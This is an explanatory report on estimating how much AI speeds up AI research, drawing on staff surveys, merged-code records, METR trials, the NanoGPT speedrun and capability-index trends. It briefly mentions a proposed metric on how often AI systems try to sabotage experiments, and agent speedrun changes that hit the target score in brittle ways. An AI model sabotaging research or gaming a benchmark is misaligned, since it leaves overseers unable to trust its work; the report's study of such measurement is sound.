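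One clue to what the survey's 4x figure means is Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall pace of progress through productivity alone would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt estimates that it would take about 5x and believes the AI Futures Project's model would give about 8x. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, the 40x estimate implies a labor exponent of about 0.25, slightly below the lowest value Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible. Either Anthropic thinks labor matters much less than outside forecasters do, or its survey measured something weaker than serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt suspects the answers may mostly reflect respondents' mood.

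Careful wording doesn't fully solve the problem. METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, what fraction of the value they would have produced without it, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire. Someone who answers two months should also answer one half, and more than two copies, since extra people are worth less than extra speed. METR found a meaningful gap between the answers about months and those about value, and the answers about copies were not clearly larger. Many respondents probably based all three answers on one general impression of how useful AI is.

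### Counting extra work at full value

People who think about speed tend to report current work acceleration, which includes work they would have skipped without AI. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The rest of the week is no faster, so the speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, although the website may add very little to the person's research.

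This is METR's main explanation for the gap between the median answers of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value. METR had expected a larger gap. It also guesses that Anthropic's respondents think of the tasks they do now that they have AI, which would inflate their answers in the same way.

Anthropic's 2025 survey allows a rough estimate of this bias. According to The AI Report, employees used Claude in 60 percent of their work, and 27 percent of that assisted work was on tasks nobody would otherwise have done, so about 16 percent of all their work was new. If the reported gain of 1.5 counted the new work at full value, it would fall to about 1.4 with that work valued at half as much as the rest, and to about 1.25 with it valued at nothing. The percentages are second-hand, and some of the new work may have been very valuable, but this much low-value work could account for up to half of the reported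 gain.

Using records of what people did instead of their impressions doesn't solve this problem. METR's analysis of its own staff's Claude Code transcripts treats the time savings as a soft upper bound, and its author believes the true gain is substantially lower.

### Labor mistaken for progress

The *AI 2027* survey asked about the right quantity, the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance. But Lifland concluded from the other answers that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between faster labor and faster progress. He expects most researchers to adjust too little for this difference, especially when they fill out a form without anyone talking it through with them.

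If every respondent had reported a labor multiplier instead of a progress multiplier, the median answer of 1.2 would correspond to a progress multiplier of only about 1.1, and the one answer of 2 would correspond to about 1.5.

The scenario used lower multipliers than the survey, 1.05 for December 2024 and 1.13 for April 2025. Lifland said this was partly because the survey compared the present with a world without AI from after 2022, while he believed the scenario's baseline also included AI from 2023. He and his colleagues also gave weight to their own views because they had thought about the question for longer than the respondents. But he could not recall exactly how they got from the survey to the published figures, and said they had not spent much time on numbers this early in the story. The group has since lowered its estimate for that period further. The scenario's starting values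 are therefore better read as the group's judgment, with the survey as a rough check, than as data.

### Who answers, and when

Frontier researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and they work on large, old codebases. A founder building a new application has neither problem, so AI helps the founder more. Lifland therefore predicted that people outside frontier research would report larger speedups, and said that forecasters should give by far the most weight to frontier researchers' answers.

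METR's sample of 349 included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. About 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, so respondents may have unusually strong views on AI. About 70 percent of the participants were paid. METR recruited some of the others through its staff's networks, where far more people responded. The survey is useful for comparing answers to different questions, but its medians are a poor estimate for any AI laboratory.

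Surveys inside a company have a different difficulty because the employees built the product. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

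The productivity survey dates from the same period. Anthropic released the model for internal use on February 24 and published the system card on April 7, so nobody surveyed had used it for more than six weeks. After such a short time, people remember the tasks that suddenly became quick but may not have noticed which slow tasks now hold them up.

Survey answers can change after a short conversation with the respondents. In another survey, Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One said yes, and four more saw a 50 percent chance that it could after three months of work on the software around the model. Anthropic did not discuss the question with respondents, but suspects that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had for the previous model. The later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports an extended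 staff survey about Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, points to an extreme gap between what respondents thought the model could already do and what they thought likely within three months.

METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others gave descriptions that did not fit what METR knows of current AI systems. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this showed more output rather than more valuable output. The last two gave too little information to judge.

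Averaging researchers' reported speedups can give the wrong overall speedup even when every report is accurate. Suppose half of a project's working time goes to coding and half to analysis, and different people do each. If the coders report a speedup of 12.3 and the analysts 1.3, the geometric mean is 4. But the project still takes about 43 percent of its former working time, so the actual speedup is only 2.4. The company could increase it by moving coders into analysis, but not within a few weeks of getting a new model.

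### Comparing beliefs with measured time

METR has tested how accurate such self-reports are. In early 2025 it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on real tasks in their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but the measured times showed that it had made them about 20 percent slower.

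The finding that AI slowed people down applies to those developers and the tools of that time, and is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. The gap between the speedup people perceived and the measured effect is more relevant, but applying it to other surveys requires an assumption about whether the error grows with the time a task takes. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI seemed to take 80 minutes with it, but actually took about 120. People may underestimate their time with AI by a constant proportion, so that the true time is always 1.5 times what they think. Or they may overlook a fixed amount of work, such as writing instructions and checking results, which took 40 minutes in this example.

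| Reported speedup | True speedup if real time is 1.5 times what people think | True speedup if people overlook 40 minutes in every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.9 |

The developers in the trial all used similar tools and reported modest gains, so the trial can't show which column is right. A reported 4 could therefore mean 2.7 or 1.5, before any allowance for low-value work. The error could also have shrunk since then as people gained experience with AI, or grown as they began to leave long tasks to agents and stopped keeping track of time.

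METR ran a second trial in late 2025. This time AI did speed developers up, by a factor between 1.04 and 1.2. METR believes these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. The choice of tasks complicates both trials. Developers who know they may have to work without AI probably propose different tasks than they would if they were sure of having it or sure of not having it. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, since participants have to do more work by hand.

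Surveys generally show larger gains than experiments, but METR warns that exaggeration may not explain the whole difference. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. As far as METR knows, its early-2025 trial is the only study that collected both self-reports and measurements from the same people. The usual discount applied to self-reports for optimism is therefore based on 16 people using tools that are now well over a year old.

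### Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Amodei

Some forecasters weigh all of this themselves and state a number. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic's AI gave a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He called the estimate low-confidence and imprecise. His evidence included conversations with Anthropic employees, and he thought the estimates of those who had considered the question in some detail were closer to 1.5 than to 4. He guessed 1.3 for Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. By the time of the AI Futures Project's Q2 2026 forecast update, his private estimate had risen to 1.7. Redwood Research's formula converts accelerations of 1.55 and 1.7 into progress multipliers of 1.27 and 1.34.

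Greenblatt considers the uplift figure one of the most informative numbers about how close AI companies are to automating research. His median estimate is that in 4 years there will be an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. If he came to believe that serial labor acceleration is 4, he would tentatively shorten that estimate to about 1.3 years. Almost all of the change would come from learning that AI is already more capable than he thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

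In the same second-quarter update, Kokotajlo estimated a coding uplift of 2. He took METR's 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and also considered Anthropic's 4 and Greenblatt's 1.7, reasoning that an estimate for coding alone should be higher than an estimate for all research work. If coding takes half of working time and AI helps with nothing else, a coding uplift of 2 gives a labor acceleration of 1.33 and a multiplier of about 1.2. If AI also makes the other half 1.3 times as fast, the multiplier is 1.3.

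Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in February 2026, before his staff had Mythos Preview, that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. That implies a labor acceleration of about 1.45 to 1.6 if he meant all AI progress, or 1.3 to 1.4 if he meant algorithmic progress alone. In the same month, the median employee in the Opus 4.6 survey reported 2.

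These estimates agree fairly well, at roughly 1.2 to 1.35, but they are not independent. Kokotajlo used Greenblatt's figure, and Greenblatt relied partly on the impressions of people who work for Amodei. The estimates also refer to different months and models. They are still better guides than the raw survey averages, because all three men considered the whole research process instead of their own week's work. A figure of about 1.3 seems reasonable for a leading laboratory in the first half of 2026, and no survey has provided the evidence needed to support a figure above 2.

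### A better survey

A survey could ask directly for the quantity that the conversion formula needs:

> Imagine that for the next month all technical staff work without AI tools, but do X hours of work in every hour, in meetings and reading as well as coding. The company has the same chips as now. For what X would the month's research be worth as much to the company as it will be with the tools?

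This wording states the baseline, covers the whole company, holds compute fixed and asks about value. It leaves the analyst to convert the labor figure into progress, because respondents have done this badly and the analyst can redo the calculation when better estimates of the exponents appear. A second question could ask what share of last month's work the respondent would have skipped without AI, which would expose answers that count the extra work at full value. An interviewer should then go through the responses with each person, since Anthropic has found that this changes their answers.

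METR and Greenblatt disagree somewhat about whom to ask. METR recommends managers and researchers who study productivity, because they are closer to experts on what spending on AI tools achieves and may be less biased than the staff who use the tools. Greenblatt prefers employees who understand the different notions of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, and he cares more about that than about an unbiased sample. METR's own staff, who gave the lowest answers in its survey, fit his description fairly well. METR tentatively thinks that knowing its earlier findings made their answers more accurate, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected. Surveying managers and informed employees separately would at least show how much the choice of respondents matters.

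Greenblatt would like an outside organization to run the survey, with the same questions at every AI company. A company has reason to want a high figure to impress customers and investors, or a low one if its safety policy limits acceleration. If a company runs its own survey, he wants it to publish the question and how long people spent on it, and to disclose if the survey was low-effort. He would also like named leaders, such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, to state their own estimates.

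METR also asked respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for one month, and the median answer was 29 percent. METR considers this weak evidence, because the answers varied enormously and because most of the benefit of an employee's extra work goes to the employer. It suggests asking employers instead, and making the choice real by taking the tools away for a month from some randomly chosen participants. It also wants to survey the same people again to see whether the gains they later report match their forecasts.

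## Estimating the multiplier from output records and controlled tests

Surveys show what researchers believe about their own speed, but companies also have records of what their staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay on how far the company has automated its own work, reports that its engineers merged on average 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so using an earlier baseline year from that period would hardly change the figure.

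### From code to labor acceleration

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa estimated the effect on research as a whole in July 2026. He treats research as a combination of two inputs, code and everything else (reading, planning, running experiments, discussing results):

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents are the shares of time that researchers spent on code and on other work before AI, which Kwa assumes were equal. If code output increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output increases by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This is a serial labor acceleration, which still has to be converted into a progress multiplier. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code and that a line of code is worth as much as it was before.

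The result depends heavily on the coding share. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other research work. This is separate from the elasticity between labor and compute. Kwa replaced the formula with a CES function, which allows other elasticities, and the result barely changed.

If the elasticity is 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. For code output to have risen eightfold anyway, AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. Researchers would then spend only 17 percent of their time coding and the rest on other work. The labor acceleration is 2.75.

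If the elasticity is 2, code is a good replacement for other work, so researchers spend 83 percent of their time coding. AI then needs to make each hour of coding only 4.8 times as productive to explain the same output, and the labor acceleration is 2.91.

Code output is therefore more informative than coding speed. If Anthropic had reported only that AI made an hour of coding 8 times as productive, the labor acceleration could range from 2.2 to 4.5 for the same two elasticities.

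The close agreement is also partly a coincidence, as Kwa's approximation for elasticities near 1 shows:

change in ln U ≈ b(1 − b) × ((ln M)² / 2 − ln M) × (σ − 1)

Here U is the labor acceleration, M is the increase in code output, b is the share of time spent coding before AI, and σ is the elasticity. The middle term is zero at M = e², or about 7.4. At M = 8 it is 0.08, so changing σ by one unit changes U by about 2 percent. The equations give much wider ranges for U when M is far from e².

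| Increase in code output | Labor acceleration, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 8 times | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 30 times | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Anthropic's code output is growing quickly, so this advantage won't last. Kwa notes that extrapolating the trend would put output at more than 10 times the old level by the end of June 2026.

The eightfold increase also rules out very low elasticities. At an elasticity of zero, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. At 0.3, AI would have to make coding about 114 times as productive, and researchers would spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

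### How much of the code counts?

The main weakness of the calculation is that it assumes new code is as good as old code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, and Kwa considers several possible reasons.

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code the most, so much of the additional output is less important code. Adjusting for this lowers the estimated labor acceleration to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of the old coding time went into low-stakes code. The adjusted estimate is also more sensitive to the elasticity, which can change it by up to 17 percent in either direction.

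AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy", and the tools were much older than Anthropic's. Taken at face value, the estimate reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Also correcting for low-stakes code gives a labor acceleration of 1.8 to 2.1.

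Kwa doubts that verbosity accounts for much more than a factor of 2, because of when the increase occurred. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and his impression is that newer models are not much more verbose. Even if verbosity explained the entire increase up to the end of 2025, the 3.2-fold growth since then would be enough for a labor acceleration of 1.8. But he warns that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

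Some code does something new but contributes little to research. People at METR have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Claude did more useful work of this kind at Anthropic in April 2026, when it made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them but, as with the extra work that inflates survey answers, that doesn't make them worth four years of research labor.

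Kwa sets a lower limit on the value of such code. He estimates that most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on these side projects. Someone who spends an hour on one instead of on core code presumably thinks the result is worth the hour. The same work would have taken less than 25 hours by hand, so the code is worth at least 4 percent as much as core code per hour of manual work. This assumes people choose their tasks sensibly. If they write more code because it has become fun or because company policy encourages it, output can rise with almost no benefit to research. Kwa expects this distortion to get worse as AI gets faster.

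He is less worried about how Anthropic counts people. It divides the code by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months. Salespeople who start coding would probably lower the average, while occasional contributors who stop would raise it. It may matter more who writes the extra code, because a large gain outside research would be weak evidence about the pace of research.

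Kwa's central estimate is a labor acceleration of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. He uses Redwood Research's formula to convert his uncorrected figure of 2.83 into a progress multiplier of 1.77. The multipliers in the table come from the same formula, applied to the corrected figures.

| Assumption about the new code | Labor acceleration | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| It is as valuable as the old code | 2.8 | 1.8 |
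| Much of it is low-stakes | 2.3–2.7 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Much of it is low-stakes, and AI uses 1.8 times as many lines | 1.8–2.1 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Only 2.5 times as much of it is real code | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The last row comes from an objection by Nate Rush, one of several people at METR who disagree with Kwa. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value. The true increase would then be about 2.5-fold, and he thinks the argument "falls apart". He also thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric.

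Rush's guess gives a multiplier of about 1.3, the same as Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Amodei's estimates suggest. Whether the multiplier was closer to 1.3 or 1.8 in mid-2026 therefore depends largely on how much of the new code is useful. Anthropic could investigate this by asking engineers to rate a random sample of merged code. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August risk report says that AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That doesn't settle the question, because every row of the table is consistent with it.

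Any help from AI with work other than coding would raise all four rows somewhat.

### Pricing AI research against human labor

Another approach is to compare how much AI agents and people spend to find the same research improvement. METR found in earlier benchmarks that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because they find the easy improvements quickly and then stall. METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement.

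METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The models are tiny compared with commercial ones, but at least one method invented for the competition, the Muon optimizer, is now widely used.

To estimate the price of human research, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8 percent, or roughly 14 hours per percent. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record. METR settled on about 16 hours per percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure leaves out time spent thinking about ideas between projects, the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired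 some records, and computing costs, which were small for the contributors METR interviewed.

METR then had six AI models try to improve the record from March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, which had to cover running the model and using up to 32 chips for experiments. Many apparent improvements turned out to be noise when METR ran the code again. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, improving the time by about 1.5 percent with a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 was next, with an improvement of about 1 percent and a horizon of $2,300.

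The competition's maintainer estimated that about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas were good enough to accept, but that these accounted for only 50 to 60 percent of the speedup. Most were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes were brittle, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target score.

The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed price of human research. At $1,000 per percent, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. METR argues that the ranking of models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, though at the lowest price GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead.

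An expenditure horizon measures a one-time gain, so it is not a progress multiplier. If an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice won't double the gain, because it has already found the improvements it can find. METR compares this to picking the apples one can reach. Estimating a multiplier would also require knowing how often new improvements come within the agent's reach.

Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun reduced the training time by 57 percent between January 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, the 1.5 percent improvement that Opus 4.8 found is worth roughly eight days of progress. If a new model came out every two months and found an improvement of the same size, agents working alone would make progress on the speedrun about 1.1 times as fast. This estimate leaves out what people can achieve together with agents, which METR considers an important gap. METR also doesn't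 know whether developers had trained their models on the speedrun. If they had, the results could overstate what agents can do on new problems.

### Impressive figures that measure something else

Companies publish other figures that are easy to mistake for multipliers. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025. This share doesn't measure how much code the company produces. It would be 80 percent if AI wrote code that engineers would otherwise have written themselves, with no increase in output, or if engineers wrote as much as before and AI added four lines for each of theirs, making output five times as high. Even that increase in output wouldn't measure how much faster research is going. Anthropic expects human review to limit progress if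 people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure measures autonomy, not speed, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It is based on Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

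Suppose the 26 percent refers to the time the work used to take, and AI doesn't speed up anything else. If supervising took no time, staff would finish the same work in 74 percent of the time, for a labor acceleration of 1.35 and a multiplier of about 1.2. If supervising took as long as doing the work, the acceleration would be 1. The work on which Claude only collaborates could add a great deal to either figure, but the index doesn't show how much. A task can also move from AL3 to AL4 because a researcher has stopped giving detailed instructions, even if the task takes as long as before.

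The rating method adds more uncertainty. Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index could still be useful for tracking change within Anthropic if the company keeps the method the same.

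Anthropic's largest number comes from a test that it repeats for every new model. It asks Claude to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The 52 describes the speed of the code, and converting it into a labor acceleration would require knowing how long a person would take to reach 52, which Anthropic doesn't report. The result also depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The best agent improved the NanoGPT code, which people had been working on for almost two years, by only about 1.5 percent. The two results come from different models and tasks, but a company's main training code is probably more like the NanoGPT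 code than like an unoptimized exercise.

In another Anthropic experiment, two researchers worked for about a week on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. AI agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. The ratio of these percentages, about four, is not a speed multiplier, because nobody knows how long people would need to reach 97 percent, or whether they ever would. People also chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

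### Records that companies could keep

Companies could replace many of the guesses in these calculations with data. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Several concern human oversight, including one on how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The metrics in the table would be the most useful for estimating a multiplier.

| Metric | What it would add | How it could mislead |
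|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time by activity | How much time goes into coding, and how AI changes that | Software misses thinking done away from the screen |
| Compute by use | How many chips run AI researchers and how many run experiments | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Defects in AI-generated work | How far to discount the growth in code | Reviewers may be better at spotting human errors than AI errors |
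| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | The pace of algorithmic progress | It doesn't show how much of the gain is due to AI |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | The size and skill of the staff that AI assists | Headcount can rise during automation, because people become more valuable for the remaining tasks |

Time records would improve Kwa's calculation the most. If a company can reconstruct the share of time its researchers used to spend coding, that figure would replace his assumption that it was half. The present share would then show the elasticity between coding and other work. If researchers still spend half their time coding, the elasticity is close to 1. If the share has dropped from half to a sixth, it is about 0.5. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting time records with software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, though companies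 would have to deal with privacy concerns.

Compute records are easier to collect, since companies already track their chips closely, but they reveal strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Partial disclosures are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, this could mean an increase from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

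Even complete records could miss a sudden change. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could take over nearly all research tasks while progress still depended on one task that only people could do, such as setting the overall direction. Most of the metrics would then show high automation but little acceleration. If AI later learned to do that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely moved. Companies might also understate their automation to avoid government intervention, so Chan and colleagues want independent organizations to check the data.

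### What a trial without AI would need

The most direct test would be to take AI away from some research teams and compare their progress with that of teams that keep it. METR says this experiment would be very informative but hard to organize. A company could choose the teams at random and make participation part of the job, which would avoid the volunteer bias that METR suspects in its late-2025 trial.

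The trial should assign whole teams rather than individuals, since colleagues share code and ideas. Each team would need the same amount of experiment compute and a goal that the company can measure, such as reducing the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. Because compute is fixed, the ratio of the two groups' progress would be a progress multiplier for teams of that kind, and no conversion formula would be needed.

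Chan and colleagues propose adding a third group, in which AI works alone, to show whether people still add anything. They would have the company decide in advance how people and AI will work together, and report how skilled the people are. The choice of goals also affects the comparison, because vague, long-term problems favor people working with AI, while well-defined tasks that can be split up favor AI alone.

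Detecting a small multiplier in a controlled test takes more comparable research teams than most companies have. If teams with identical tools typically differ in their monthly progress by a factor of about 1.6, a company would need about 57 teams with AI and 57 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a multiplier of 1.3 at the 5 percent significance level. For a multiplier of 2, it would need about nine of each. The company could reduce these numbers by having each team work for a month with AI and a month without it.

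The teams without AI would also be an imperfect human-only baseline. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months. People in that position would need time to get back into practice, so a trial that started immediately would exaggerate AI's contribution. They would also have to work in a codebase that Claude had largely written. On the other hand, they would benefit from tools that other teams had built with AI, which would understate AI's contribution.

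A less disruptive trial would withhold only the newest model. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomized trial of how much extra AI capability adds to productivity. A company could run one at each internal release by giving the new model to half its teams six weeks early. If four successive models each made research 1.1 times as fast as the one before, the combined multiplier would be 1.1^4, or about 1.46, relative to the model that preceded all four. Small errors in each trial would also compound, and six weeks may be too short for teams to learn to use a new model well. A company that started now would also have to estimate the gains from its earlier models in some other way.

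## Estimating the multiplier from the trend in model capabilities

If AI makes research faster, a company's models should also start to improve faster. The company can plot the scores of successive models over time, fit a line, look for a bend, and ask how much of the bend AI caused. The method doesn't require a survey or require anyone to give up their AI tools. Working out how much AI contributed is the hardest step, because scores also rise faster when a company trains a larger model or has an unusually good idea.

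### One score for every model

A single benchmark can't show a trend over several years, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its simplest form:

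benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The method fits capabilities and difficulties to all known results, so it can rate a model tested on only some of the benchmarks, though with more uncertainty.

Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets of results, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

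To look for a bend in the trend, Anthropic keeps only the models that scored higher than all their predecessors. It fits one straight line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means scores rise twice as fast after the breakpoint.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got slope ratios between 1.86 and about 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and with the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later than it did, the 4.3 ratio would have been roughly half as large.

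The distance from the old trend is a steadier measure because it doesn't require fitting a slope to one or two models. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a line through earlier models that rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of that trend.

### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people behind the gains confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic published no details of the gains because they would reveal sensitive research, but it gave external reviewers more information. It also cited its staff survey and its finding that early claims of major AI discoveries had proved overstated on inspection.

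Interviews can establish who had an idea more easily than how long the work would have taken without AI. A researcher may credit a colleague with a discovery and overlook the coding tools that made it possible to test it a month sooner. Anthropic's code records suggest that such help was already considerable in the last quarter of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level.

Even so, AI was probably too weak at the time to explain the bend. If all the extra code was as valuable as the old code, Kwa's method and Redwood Research's formula give an overall speedup of about 1.2. Greenblatt's guess that Opus 4.5 gave a serial labor acceleration of 1.3 implies an overall speedup of only 1.1. Both speedups are far below the smallest slope ratio, 1.86, so Anthropic's conclusion looks right even without the interviews.

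Anthropic's argument about timing is weaker. The company points out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building the model, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Anthropic argues that even if AI had caused the bend, "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing."

In a footnote to the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt objects that this "seems backward", because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. He considers this a minor to moderate problem with the assessment.

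Greenblatt is right that the delay leaves it unclear how much Mythos Preview itself helps but can't make an AI-caused bend less worrying. A stronger model might add little if experiment compute were already limiting research, but Anthropic would have to show that. The objection doesn't change Anthropic's conclusion about April, since the bend probably had a cause other than AI.

### Other reasons for a bend

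One possible cause of the jump is a larger training run, since extra training compute raises the AECI just as better algorithms do. Suppose training compute normally grows fourfold a year and accounts for half of the 13.6 points. A run about three times as large as the trend predicted would then add all 5.8 points. If Mythos-class models are larger than Opus-class ones, this could explain much of the jump. It would also explain why Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, were on the old trend.

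The index is also least reliable for the best models. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few tests were left to determine the model's score. Under the formula above, going from 95 to 98 percent on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as going from 50 to 72 percent. A few badly written questions or a little luck can therefore change a top model's estimate considerably.

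To test how far its results depended on the data, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and recalculated the index for past dates using only the results available then. The bend remained, but its size varied significantly. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest source of uncertainty, and its error bars cover only part of that uncertainty. They come from recalculating the index 100 times with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, which can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

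Internal benchmarks could introduce such a bias, because companies tend to track the skills they are trying to improve. METR raised a similar concern when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, before its release. According to Anthropic, METR found the model much better than other Claude models on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments. An index made up mostly of tasks with clear scores can therefore rise faster than a model's ability to do research.

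### How long a speedup takes to appear

A new model can't affect the trend until people have used it to make discoveries, the company has trained another model using those discoveries, and someone has tested that model. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. A model that finished training in July could therefore benefit from at most about five months of research done with Mythos Preview, and less if training took long.

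Small speedups also take a long time to distinguish from noise. If algorithms contribute half of the usual 13.6 points a year, a progress multiplier of 1.3 adds only about two points a year. The 95 percent interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, a width equal to more than five years of such gains. The method is more sensitive than this comparison suggests, because errors that affect all models alike partly cancel out in a trend, but a multiplier of 1.3 could easily go unnoticed for a year or two.

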